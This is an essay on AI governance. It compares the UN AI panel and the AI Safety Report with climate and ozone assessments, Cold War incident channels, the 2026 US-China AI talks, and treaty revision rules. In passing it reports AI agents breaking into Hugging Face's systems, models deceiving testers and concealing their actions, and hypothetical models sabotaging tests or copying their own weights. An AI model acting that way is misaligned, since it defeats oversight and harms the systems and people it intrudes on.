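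The ozone panels explain only part of the difference. Chemical companies had substitutes to sell, and industrial countries, on Barrett's account, would have wanted a ban anyway. Climate scientists were no less thorough, but governments faced a much more expensive remedy. Assessment seems to speed up and direct policies that governments already have some reason to want, but it does little to create that reason. The ozone record also suggests that governments can act on findings without approving them, provided that something obliges them to respond.

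### The UN Panel

The UN Panel's founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), requires it to produce one report a year that is based on existing research and is relevant to policy without prescribing any. The Panel can add thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. Its remit excludes military AI, and therefore some of the questions on which rival states most need a common view.

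Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly appointed them from a list that the Secretary-General drew up after an open call. Candidates had to disclose any conflicts of interest. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and the United States and China each have two. The members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a pioneer of modern AI, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

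Countries disagreed about how much influence governments should have over the Panel. According to Oweke's article for the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted governments to have some guidance over its administration and a larger part in nominating experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The richer countries largely prevailed. The negotiators could not agree on detailed rules of procedure, so they left them out. The IPCC and its biodiversity counterpart each have a plenary of member states to decide such matters, but the Panel does not.

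The General Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote. In February 2026, however, the United States demanded a recorded vote on the list of members and called the Panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The list passed by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay opposed. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine objected to the Russian member's links with a state-owned bank. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The country with the most frontier developers is therefore the Panel's main opponent. The Panel had not yet produced any findings, so the United States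 was objecting to the institution itself.

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) took office on 12 February and published their preliminary report on 1 July, twenty weeks later. The IPCC normally takes sixteen weeks for its two rounds of review alone. The Panel reports that AI capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. One study it cites found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. Tests are becoming less informative because models may have seen the answers in training, may recognise that they are being tested, and sometimes deceive the people testing them. The Panel concludes that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, systems that plan and act on their own, will follow their instructions, and notes that there are already documented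 cases in which they did not.

The report also covers the benefits of AI and their distribution, which comparisons with the IPCC tend to leave out. AI has helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease, and this worked because a network of clinics was already in place to treat the patients it identified. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries have 10%. Most governments, including many in rich countries, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

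Policymakers face what the Panel calls an evidence dilemma, in which good evidence about a risk may arrive too late for them to act on it. The Panel acknowledges that it does not know whether AI will raise productivity across economies, how much more likely it makes a deliberate pandemic, or whether the existing rules for AI work.

The Panel uses thematic briefs to address the problem of speed. The first appeared on 21 September 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which announced the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws an immediate lesson about neglected cybersecurity and a more serious one about training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. The Panel does not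 predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat that uncertainty as reassuring. It published the text unedited while world leaders were in New York, without needing approval from any UN body.

A later brief covers how countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models, which China had urged the Panel in February to treat as a core issue. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises this later brief for the UN's innovation network. The choice of topics looks sensible for a body that depends on the goodwill of 193 states, most of which worry more about missing out on AI than about losing control of it.

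### The International AI Safety Report

Before the UN Panel, the Bletchley summit had already led to a shared expert report, which appeared in an interim version in 2024 and a first full edition in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran et al., 2026) updated it in February 2026 with contributions from over 100 experts. Bengio also chairs this project. Twenty-nine states, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated someone to an advisory panel. This advisory panel gave only technical feedback (Bengio, 2026), and the report's writers had full discretion over its content.

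| Assessment | Who writes it | What governments do | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Hundreds of authors whom the Bureau selects | Set the outline, comment on drafts, approve the summary line by line | Every six to seven years |
| Ozone panels | Scientists and engineers, some from industry | Review the treaty's controls in the light of the findings | At least every four years |
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts under one chair | Nominate advisers, who comment | Yearly |
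| UN Panel | 40 members | Appoint the members | Yearly, with briefs in between |

The Safety Report concentrates on general-purpose AI and its risks, and has more specialists to draw on. The UN Panel covers a wider subject with fewer people, and has a mandate from every region. The two assessments have the same chair, and the UN Panel's members cite the Safety Report for one of their central points, that outsiders depend on developers for evidence about safety. Agreement between the two is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent assessments.

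### Evidence that companies own

Climate scientists mostly use data that they or public agencies collected from weather stations, satellites and ice cores, so a sceptical government can have its own scientists repeat the analysis. In frontier AI, by contrast, private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and hold most of the information about them. According to the UN Panel, the companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mainly see the results that developers choose to share. Assurance therefore depends on the developers' goodwill. Some promising methods need more than test results. For instance, researchers can train a detector on a model's internal activity to judge whether the model is being honest, but an outsider needs deep access to the model to check the detector.

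The General Assembly gave the Panel no power to demand any of this. Its members can synthesise existing research, but they cannot use research that a company keeps to itself.

The ozone regime faced a milder version of the same problem, because the people who knew whether a factory could do without a chemical worked for the companies that used it. The technology panel recruited them. This worked well partly because those companies needed replacements anyway, and because an engineer who exaggerated the difficulty of switching could expect a competitor's engineer to disagree. Oweke reports that four of the UN Panel's members have their main jobs at large American technology firms, and doubts that the panel can escape the industry's influence. Their expertise is useful, but an AI company has much less to gain from revealing that its new model is dangerous than an electronics firm had from finding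 a new solvent.

An assessment of frontier AI can probably be no better than the disclosure rules in the few countries where its developers work. The EU will require providers of high-risk systems on its market to report serious incidents. Similar rules, or national testing institutes that may share their findings, would help the Panel more than adding members would.

### Experts who disagree

Climate scientists argue about how much warming to expect, but few dispute what causes it. AI experts disagree about whether the worst outcomes are even possible, partly because those outcomes involve systems that nobody has built yet. A panel can report only what everyone accepts, but that would leave out much of what governments want to know. Or it can describe the dispute.

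The UN Panel has a mandate to record disagreement as well as consensus, and its report does this well on employment. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by about 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect. The members report both findings and suggest that different national institutions may explain the gap. The report is less helpful on the Panel's own divisions. According to a disclaimer, it reflects a "broad consensus" and no member need endorse every point, so readers cannot tell which points divided the members or how many dissented. Britain's representative anticipated this problem in February, when he urged the members to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish the procedure.

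Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the Panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither the people who design them nor where their objectives come from. He contrasts this with earlier definitions. The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, referred to "human-defined objectives" in 2019 but dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The EU's AI Act of 2024 at least kept the idea that someone designs a system to operate with some autonomy. Salvaggio argues that policies based on the Panel's definition will repeat its omissions. He also thinks that Bengio's warnings about extreme risk serve as free advertising for the industry.

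The charge that the Panel erases responsibility is too strong. Salvaggio quotes a line from the report that names design and deployment decisions as the primary drivers of harm, and elsewhere the members point out that private firms decide on training data, safeguards and release. The September brief likewise traces the agents' behaviour to training methods and careless security, both of which are human choices. Salvaggio's criticism is stronger when applied to the definition alone, because people who draft laws and treaties tend to copy definitions without the surrounding text. An agreement that adopted this definition would have to state separately whom it binds.

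### Findings that expire

If the doubling time that the Panel cites holds, the length of the software tasks that leading systems can complete will multiply by three to eight between one annual report and the next, and by more than a thousand over a six-year cycle like the IPCC's. Findings about what models cannot do go out of date especially quickly. On FrontierMath, a hard test of mathematical reasoning, the best score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

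Annual reports and quick briefs are a reasonable adjustment, but they give up some of the extensive review that helped make the IPCC authoritative. Nobody can process 40,000 comments in a few weeks, and Oweke notes that the briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The Panel could lose a good deal of credibility over one serious mistake in a brief, particularly with a government that already considers it illegitimate. It may do best to limit the briefs to narrow questions, such as what happened in an incident, and leave contested judgements to the annual report.

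Fast assessments are also of limited use while no government has to respond to them. The ozone panels report to governments that are required by treaty to reconsider their controls. The UN Panel presents its work at the Global Dialogue, which lasts at most two days a year and does not require governments to act. The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, offers slightly more, because the UN General Assembly has instructed the co-chairs to consult governments and agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The Panel plans its next annual report for that meeting, so any text from those talks will be the first that governments have negotiated with the Panel's findings available to them. The General Assembly may then decide, in its 2027–28 session, whether the Panel continues.

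## Warning other states of an accident

A government that has to respond to an accident needs to hear about it within hours, preferably from the state where it began, and can't wait for a scientific panel to explain it. Such warnings are the easiest form of cooperation between rivals, because the sender gives up no technology and accepts no limit on its own programme. But the sender has to admit a failure, and it may reveal something useful about how its systems work.

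Three arrangements from the Cold War show what rivals will agree to tell each other. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up the hotline, a direct line between their leaders. In May 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which covers dangerous encounters between their navies. In September 1986, five months after the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear power station, the IAEA's members adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

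| | Hotline | Incidents at Sea | Early notification convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a message | An emergency, which either leader may define | A planned action that endangers ships or aircraft; a collision or other incident | An accident whose radioactive release has crossed a border, or may, and could affect safety in another state |
| Who sends it | The head of government | Ships, by signal; after an incident, the navy, through the other side's naval attaché | The government responsible for the facility, directly or through the IAEA |
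| What it must contain | Anything | For planned dangers, a public warning, normally three to five days ahead; after an incident, "appropriate information" | Time, place and nature of the accident, then its cause, the release, the weather and protective measures |
| Duty to answer | None, but each side must deliver messages to its leader promptly | A yearly meeting to review incidents | Prompt answers to an affected state's questions, as far as is reasonably practicable |

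### The hotline

During the Cuban Missile Crisis, a long letter from Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach President Kennedy. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled that his embassy sent its coded telegrams through Western Union, whose messenger came by bicycle. By the end of the crisis, Khrushchev had his reply read on Moscow radio because that was faster.

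The hotline opened ten weeks after the two governments signed the agreement. It was a pair of teleprinters, though it is popularly remembered as a red telephone. Written messages gave translators time to work and made careless phrasing less likely. A cable ran through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio link through Tangier as a backup. Crews staffed both ends day and night and exchanged test messages every hour so that they could find faults before a crisis.

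The line was first used seriously during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when the two leaders exchanged about twenty messages. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards the ship and told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why, because Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was entering the war. Two days later Kosygin used the line to threaten military action unless Israel stopped fighting. In 1979 President Carter used it to protest against the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and Leonid Brezhnev answered that the Afghan government had asked for help.

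The hotline therefore carried threats and excuses as readily as warnings. It was most useful when the sender had a true explanation for something alarming and wanted the other side to believe it.

Washington and Beijing have had much less success with similar lines. They agreed on one for their leaders in 1998 and another for their defence ministries a decade later. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart. Better equipment would not solve this problem, because Chinese officials have tended to suspect that crisis lines encourage American forces to take risks near China's coast, and to use silence to show displeasure.

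### Incidents at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships shadowed each other closely and sometimes collided. A 1972 agreement between the two countries bars captains from aiming guns or missiles at the other side's ships, staging mock attacks on them, or shining searchlights at their bridges. It also sets out signals for ships to announce what they are about to do.

The yearly meeting may have mattered as much as the rules. Naval officers reviewed the past year's incidents in private, where they didn't have to win an argument in front of the press. American naval officials reported fewer dangerous encounters, and in 1985 the political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement a quiet success for arms control. The agreement required something both navies already wanted, since each had crews at risk, so this was closer to a coordination problem than to free-riding.

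The agreement worked less well where the two sides disagreed about its scope. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea. The Americans claimed a right of passage, while the Soviet Union considered the warships to be trespassing in its territorial waters. The agreement could not settle this dispute because its rules were written for the high seas.

The United States and China have a weaker version. A 1998 agreement provides for regular talks on safety at sea, but the two sides did not add rules of behaviour until 2014, and these are not binding. China suspended the talks in August 2022 over a separate dispute, after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan.

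### After Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government did not tell its neighbours. On 28 April a monitor at Forsmark, a nuclear power station in Sweden, detected radioactive material on a worker's shoes. Swedish engineers first suspected their own reactors, then worked out from the wind direction that the material had come from the Soviet Union. That evening Soviet television broadcast a statement of a few sentences about the accident.

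The convention took effect within six months of the accident, and more than 120 states have since joined. The IAEA runs an emergency centre that is always open, each member names a contact point, and the agency holds exercises to test whether the contact points respond. But the state that has had the accident judges whether the release could matter to other states, and it faces no penalty if it stays silent. The duty to notify does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, although the five recognised nuclear powers said they would report them voluntarily.

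Japan reported on the Fukushima disaster of 2011, but South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it before releasing contaminated water into the sea. A clearer failure came in autumn 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a by-product of nuclear fuel. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak plant reprocesses spent fuel. The amounts that reached Europe were harmless, but the release at its source must have been large. Russia denied that there had been an accident at Mayak, and no state has notified the others of an accident that would explain the release.

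The convention could not make Russia admit the accident, but neighbouring countries found out anyway. Their finding out depended heavily on the wind. When a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the same site in 1957, the fallout came down inside the Soviet Union, and the government concealed the accident for about three decades.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The AI version began in 2026 with a series of summits mostly about trade. In May, Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The White House's account dealt mainly with economic ties, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China*. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) forecast three more meetings that year and interpreted China's approach as an effort to hold off new tariffs and export controls.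 The planned meetings gave officials on both sides a reason to look for points of agreement.

Two incidents then made AI accidents a diplomatic subject. Over the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 18 September, CNN reported a near miss from the spring, which Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells. An analyst with US special forces had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and troops had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter.

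Two days after CNN's story, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York for talks on trade and AI. The UN Panel published its brief on loss of control the next day. Huxiu suggests that the ship affair led to the incident channel, but the only evidence is the order of the dates. Neither government has connected the two, and preparations for a summit usually start more than four days ahead.

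On 24 September, the day of his talks with Xi in Washington, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic but that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", according to Business Standard's *Trump to discuss AI with Xi* (2026). Over the following two days, the governments still announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which would meet again by November, and a channel for messages about incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' texts, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, and the Chinese text refers to AI. The two sides also agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

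The negotiators kept the channel separate from their disputes over technology. According to Huxiu, the American trade representative said chip controls were not on the agenda. China went ahead with the talks even though American agencies had accused six Chinese companies on 8 September of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. This separation probably made the agreement possible, but it's also a weakness if China ever treats the AI channel as it treated the talks on safety at sea.

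On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, the United States tightened restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China.

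Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for closer communication on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither the incident channel nor a session of the dialogue. Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation that tried to suppress the technology.

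The Shenzhen meeting therefore produced a friendly statement of shared interest but no public terms. As of early December 2026, ten weeks after the September announcement, neither government has said that the channel is open. The hotline went from signature to operation in ten weeks, but its negotiators had already specified the cables, the equipment and the languages. A slow start is not unusual for these two governments. The Board of Trade that they agreed on in May first met on 13 November, as Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The leaders expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

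### What the two governments have not settled

The September text on the channel is one sentence long. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted at once that nobody had said which incidents would qualify or what notice each side would give. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found little more two months later. At least four things are still open:

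- **The threshold.** According to Huxiu, the two sides have not agreed on who decides that an incident is a serious threat to national security, and China objects to any definition that one side sets alone.
- **Staffing.** Bessent leads for the United States. China has not said publicly who would receive a message, and neither side has said who would be on duty at three in the morning.
- **The duty to answer.** Nothing public obliges the receiver to reply, or the sender to take questions.
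- **Company reporting.** Governments do not run the models, so they can only pass on what developers tell them.

The year's two incidents can be used to test any threshold. Developers in both countries publish open-weight models through Hugging Face, so a breach there could affect both Chinese and American users. A rule like the nuclear convention's, which applies when another state could be affected, would probably have required a message to Beijing, while a rule limited to serious threats to national security might not have. The cargo ship is a harder case because the error nearly caused a military confrontation but did no damage, and a government would be reluctant to report that it nearly boarded a ship by mistake. It is also unclear whether such a case belongs in the AI channel or the military one, so each office could assume that the other has sent the warning.

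A low threshold also creates a problem, because AI companies deal with faults and intrusions constantly, and an official who receives fifty alerts a month will stop reading them. The negotiators could avoid some of the argument over definitions by listing events instead: the theft of a frontier model's weights, an agent that breaks into systems outside its developer's control, or an AI error that sets military forces in motion. The naval agreement listed the things captains must not do instead of defining "provocation".

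Staffing is easier to settle, and practice matters more than equipment. In *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue for regular contact before a crisis. Test messages and a yearly review of past incidents would cost almost nothing. They would also show early whether China intends to answer, which the record since 2001 leaves in doubt.

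Even a perfect channel between two states would not warn any others. Nuclear accidents must be reported to every state that may be affected, and the IAEA can pass the report on. If an American or Chinese AI agent disabled hospital computers in Kenya, no comparable rule would require anyone to tell the Kenyan government. Countries without frontier developers are the most likely to need such a warning, because they have the fewest experts who could work out what had happened.

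### Why an AI accident is easier to hide

A government that conceals a large radioactive release can expect its neighbours to find out within days. Instruments detect tiny quantities of radioactive isotopes, the mixture of isotopes points to the kind of facility, and scientists can use weather records to trace the cloud back to its source.

An AI accident may happen entirely on one company's servers. If a model sabotages a safety test or copies its weights to another machine, the traces are in the company's logs, which the company can delete. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place. When an agent breaks into a foreign network, the victim can see an intrusion, but it may look like the work of any competent hacker using rented computers in a third country. The victim may not learn that an AI system was responsible, or whose it was.

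The chance of being found out affects whether a government reports an accident. Suppose that admitting an accident does the government 10 units of harm, through embarrassment and lost secrets, and that being caught hiding one does 50. A government that considers only its own interests will stay silent if the chance of discovery is below 10/50, or 20%. After Chernobyl, the chance was close to 100%. For a model that misbehaved inside a laboratory, it might be 5%, which is low enough for such a government to stay silent.

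Designers of a channel can try to change either number. If messages are confidential and the receiver promises not to use them for propaganda or sanctions, the harm to a state from admitting an accident might fall from 10 to 2. The state would then gain from silence only if the chance of discovery were below 4%. Protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reporting by companies would raise the chance of discovery.

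A state has more to gain from reporting an accident that looks like an attack. If an American AI agent got loose in a Chinese power grid, Washington would want Beijing to know that nobody had ordered it, just as Johnson wanted Kosygin to know why American aircraft were flying. A channel for such messages is therefore likely to work even between governments that distrust each other. The receiver would still have to decide whether to believe the message, because a state that had attacked on purpose could also blame a runaway agent. Logs that the other side's engineers could examine would help, though governments would be reluctant to hand them over.

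The first version of the channel will therefore probably be better at preventing mistaken retaliation than at spreading news of dangerous behaviour in laboratories. It would still be worth having, but developers elsewhere would learn most from the incidents that are easiest to hide. If a model deceives its testers in California, for example, a similar model may later do the same in Hangzhou.

A government can warn other states only about accidents it knows of, and domestic law determines what developers must report and how soon. California passed a law in 2025 that gave large developers fifteen days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people were in imminent danger. An official who learns of an accident after fifteen days can't give other states a prompt warning. The law counted a loss of control only if someone died or was injured, so an agent that broke into another company's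 computers might not have qualified. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, give most network operators four hours to report a serious one, but they were written for hacked networks rather than for models that misbehave.

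## Setting commitments and revising them

When governments agree to limit something, they also need a way to change the limit later. The climate, ozone and trade regimes have tried four ways of setting or changing commitments. Parties to the Kyoto Protocol negotiated binding targets, while the Paris Agreement lets each state choose its own. Under the Montreal Protocol, a majority can tighten existing limits for everyone. WTO members change their rules only if none of them objects.

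### Kyoto's negotiated targets

At Kyoto, negotiators bargained over an emissions target for each industrialised country. The European Union accepted a cut of 8% from 1990 levels, the United States 7% and Japan 6%. Russia only had to stay at its 1990 level, and Australia could emit 8% more. The targets applied to average emissions from 2008 to 2012, and a country that was going to miss its target could buy spare allowances from another or credits from projects in developing countries.

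The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, which produced 36% of the group's emissions, signed in 1998, but President George W. Bush rejected the treaty in 2001. According to Carbon Brief, American opponents objected mainly to the exemption of China, India and other large developing countries. The remaining countries could not reach 55% without Russia. It did not ratify until November 2004, after the EU had backed its bid to join the WTO. The protocol took effect in February 2005, seven years and two months after its adoption.

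Igor Shishlov and two colleagues examined the final accounts in 2016 and found that all 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol had complied, although nine of them emitted more than their targets and had to buy allowances or credits. Together the 36 beat their targets by 2.4 billion tonnes a year. But about 2.2 billion tonnes of this was "hot air", spare allowances that Russia, Ukraine and other former communist countries had because their heavy industry collapsed in the early 1990s. This fits the warning from Downs and colleagues that high compliance may only show that the targets were easy to meet. Emissions also grew quickly in countries that had no targets.

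Revising the targets went worse. In December 2012 the parties agreed on a second set for 2013 to 2020, but Japan and Russia declined to join. Three quarters of the parties had to ratify the new targets, which took effect on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

### Pledge and review under Paris

Under the Paris Agreement, each state submits a pledge every five years, and each pledge is supposed to go further than the last. Every two years, the state reports on its emissions and progress. Technical experts review the report, and other governments can then question it. States also assess their collective progress every five years. They are legally required to submit pledges and reports but not to hit their targets, and the compliance committee cannot punish them.

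Because the Paris Agreement set no binding targets, governments risked little by joining, and it took effect in 11 months. President Obama could also join without a vote in the Senate, where a treaty needs a two-thirds majority.

States have kept the Paris Agreement's procedural promises fairly well. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft from the November 2026 climate conference, counts 167 new pledges, 140 first reports and 112 completed expert reviews. The first reports were due at the end of 2024, so more than a quarter of the parties were almost two years late, though the poorest countries and small islands may choose their own timing. The draft also credits the agreement with significant progress. Before Paris, some projections showed more than 4°C of warming, and full implementation of current pledges would lead to about 2.6°C.

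That comparison overstates the agreement's effect, because it sets the more pessimistic forecasts of 2015 against pledges that states have yet to carry out. It also credits Paris with the effects of cheap solar and wind power, which spread faster than even optimists had forecast. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which measures the gap between pledges and goals every year, finds evidence that climate policies reduce emissions, but nobody has worked out how many of those policies governments adopted because of Paris.

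UNEP's newest report, of October 2026, which Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reposts in summary, gives these figures:

| | Change in global emissions by 2035, from 2025 levels |
|---|---|
| States carry out their new pledges in full | Down 11–15% |
| Path that keeps warming below 2°C | Down 24% |
| Path that returns warming to 1.5°C by 2100, after a peak of 1.7–1.8°C | Down 45% |

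The 2035 emissions gap to the 1.5°C path is 16 billion tonnes, more than a quarter of the 58.4 billion the world emitted in 2025. The gap would have been 25 billion tonnes under the previous year's benchmark. Most of the apparent improvement comes from the new benchmark, which UNEP adopted because warming will now exceed 1.5°C whatever governments do.

Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming under current policies, slightly more than the 2.6°C the group projected from 2021 to 2024. It concludes that the latest round of pledges brought no meaningful improvement. Emissions have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, down from 1.7% before, but over the past decade they rose in 124 countries and fell in 63.

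The Paris Agreement was meant to work by gradually raising countries' ambition, and their pledges show why it has not worked. Many countries are behind on their own targets. Those on track have typically set targets weaker than what current trends would achieve anyway, as Joeri Rogelj (2026) points out. When a government chooses its own target and reviewers can only ask questions, it can do well in every review while changing very little. The reviews do produce comparable figures on what each country is doing, which a stricter agreement would also need.

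### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its own limits

The Montreal Protocol has two procedures for change. To add a new chemical, the parties adopt an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. To tighten the limits on a chemical already listed, they can use an adjustment:

1. A party proposes the change, and the secretariat circulates the text at least six months before the annual meeting.
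2. The parties try to reach consensus.
3. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those voting can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. Six months after the formal notice, the new limit binds every party, including any that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify again.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol used both adjustment and amendment at their London meeting in June 1990. They agreed to phase out the main chemicals through an adjustment, which took effect in eight months. Two additional chemicals required an amendment, which took 25 months. In 1992 another adjustment moved the main phase-out in rich countries from 2000 to 1996. In 2007 the parties brought forward the timetable for a group of substitute chemicals by ten years.

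The Montreal Protocol's scientists reported in 2022 that the ozone layer should return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The original treaty's cuts would not have achieved this, so the recovery depends on later revisions to the treaty.

The voting rule's contribution is harder to judge. The parties have adopted every adjustment by consensus and have never held a vote. The possibility of a vote may still have helped, because a government that expects to lose has a reason to settle. But substitutes were also available, a fund helped developing countries pay for them, and trade restrictions penalized countries that stayed outside. A majority rule would work very differently if the outvoted countries faced large expenses and had no one to help pay them.

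### Consensus at the WTO

At the WTO, a decision passes if no member present formally objects. The founding agreement allows votes, but members almost never hold them. In large negotiations, they have followed the principle that nothing is agreed until everything is agreed, so that each government can accept losses in one area in exchange for gains in another.

Negotiating trade commitments in rounds worked while the membership was small. The 23 founders of GATT finished their first round of tariff cuts in about seven months in 1947. The Uruguay Round, which created the WTO, had 123 participants and took more than seven years. Its successor, the Doha Round, began in November 2001 with a deadline of January 2005. It broke down in July 2008, largely over how far India and other developing countries could raise tariffs to protect their farmers from import surges, and in 2015 the members could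 not agree to reaffirm the round.

WTO members have managed to conclude smaller agreements. They began negotiating limits on fishing subsidies in 2001, adopted some in June 2022, and brought them into force in September 2025. In 2014 India alone held up a finished agreement on customs procedures for four months, until it received assurances about its public food stocks.

India's tactic helps explain why the consensus rule persists and why decisions under it are slow. Consensus is poorer members' main protection against a deal written in Washington and Brussels, so they are unlikely to give it up. But a veto is most valuable when other members badly want an agreement, so members have an incentive to threaten one even over measures they can accept.

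Governments that want to move faster can work in a smaller group. In December 1996, 29 WTO members and applicants agreed to abolish tariffs on computers and similar goods once participants covered about 90% of world trade in those goods. They reached that share within four months. Because they represented nearly the whole market, they could extend the lower tariffs to every WTO member without worrying much about free-riders. Frontier AI is even more concentrated, so a similar threshold might suit it, although the United States and China would both have to join.

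### Leaving

A right to leave makes a treaty easier to join, but it also limits what the treaty can require, because a government that finds the terms too demanding can withdraw. Canada withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol because its emissions were far above its target. It gave the required year's notice in December 2011 and was out before anyone could hold it to account for the period that ended in 2012.

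The United States is the most important case. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the country would withdraw from the Paris Agreement. But no party could give notice until the agreement had been in force for three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. The United States therefore left in November 2020, the day after Trump lost the presidential election. Joe Biden moved to rejoin on his first day in office, and the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program dates the return to 19 February 2021. The waiting periods limited the absence to 107 days.

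The exit rules gave less protection the second time, because the three years had passed. Trump also went further on 7 January 2026, when he ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the IPCC and the UNFCCC, which no country had ever left. The formal dates for the two treaties come from the United Nations' notices to the other parties, *United States of America* (2025) and *United States of America* (2026).

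| Body | US notice or announcement | Effective | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement, first exit | 4 November 2019 | 4 November 2020 | Rejoined after 107 days |
| Paris Agreement, second exit | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | No duty to submit pledges or reports under the agreement |
| UNFCCC | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 | Still a party in December 2026; will then lose the duty to report emissions and may attend as an observer |
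| IPCC | 7 January 2026 | No formal exit procedure | Absent from sessions since March 2025, with no say over reports |
| Green Climate Fund | January 2026 | On announcement | Gives up its board seat; had already cancelled $4 billion in pledges |

The practical effects so far are smaller than the list suggests, mainly because the United States had already stopped taking part. In 2025 it sent no delegation to the climate conference, paid nothing to the IPCC and failed to report its emissions. It normally provides about 22% of the UNFCCC's core budget, and philanthropists led by Michael Bloomberg have promised to cover the shortfall. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors from American institutions on the IPCC's current reports, although the government nominated none. The *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimated that the exit from Paris cancels about 0.1°C of the improvement in projected warming.

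Other governments have not followed the United States out, but they may have less reason to raise their own pledges when the second-largest emitter has none. The United States can also still influence climate policy after leaving. In 2025 the Trump administration threatened governments with tariffs, and negotiators with the loss of visa rights, if they backed a measure to cut shipping emissions, and the measure was delayed.

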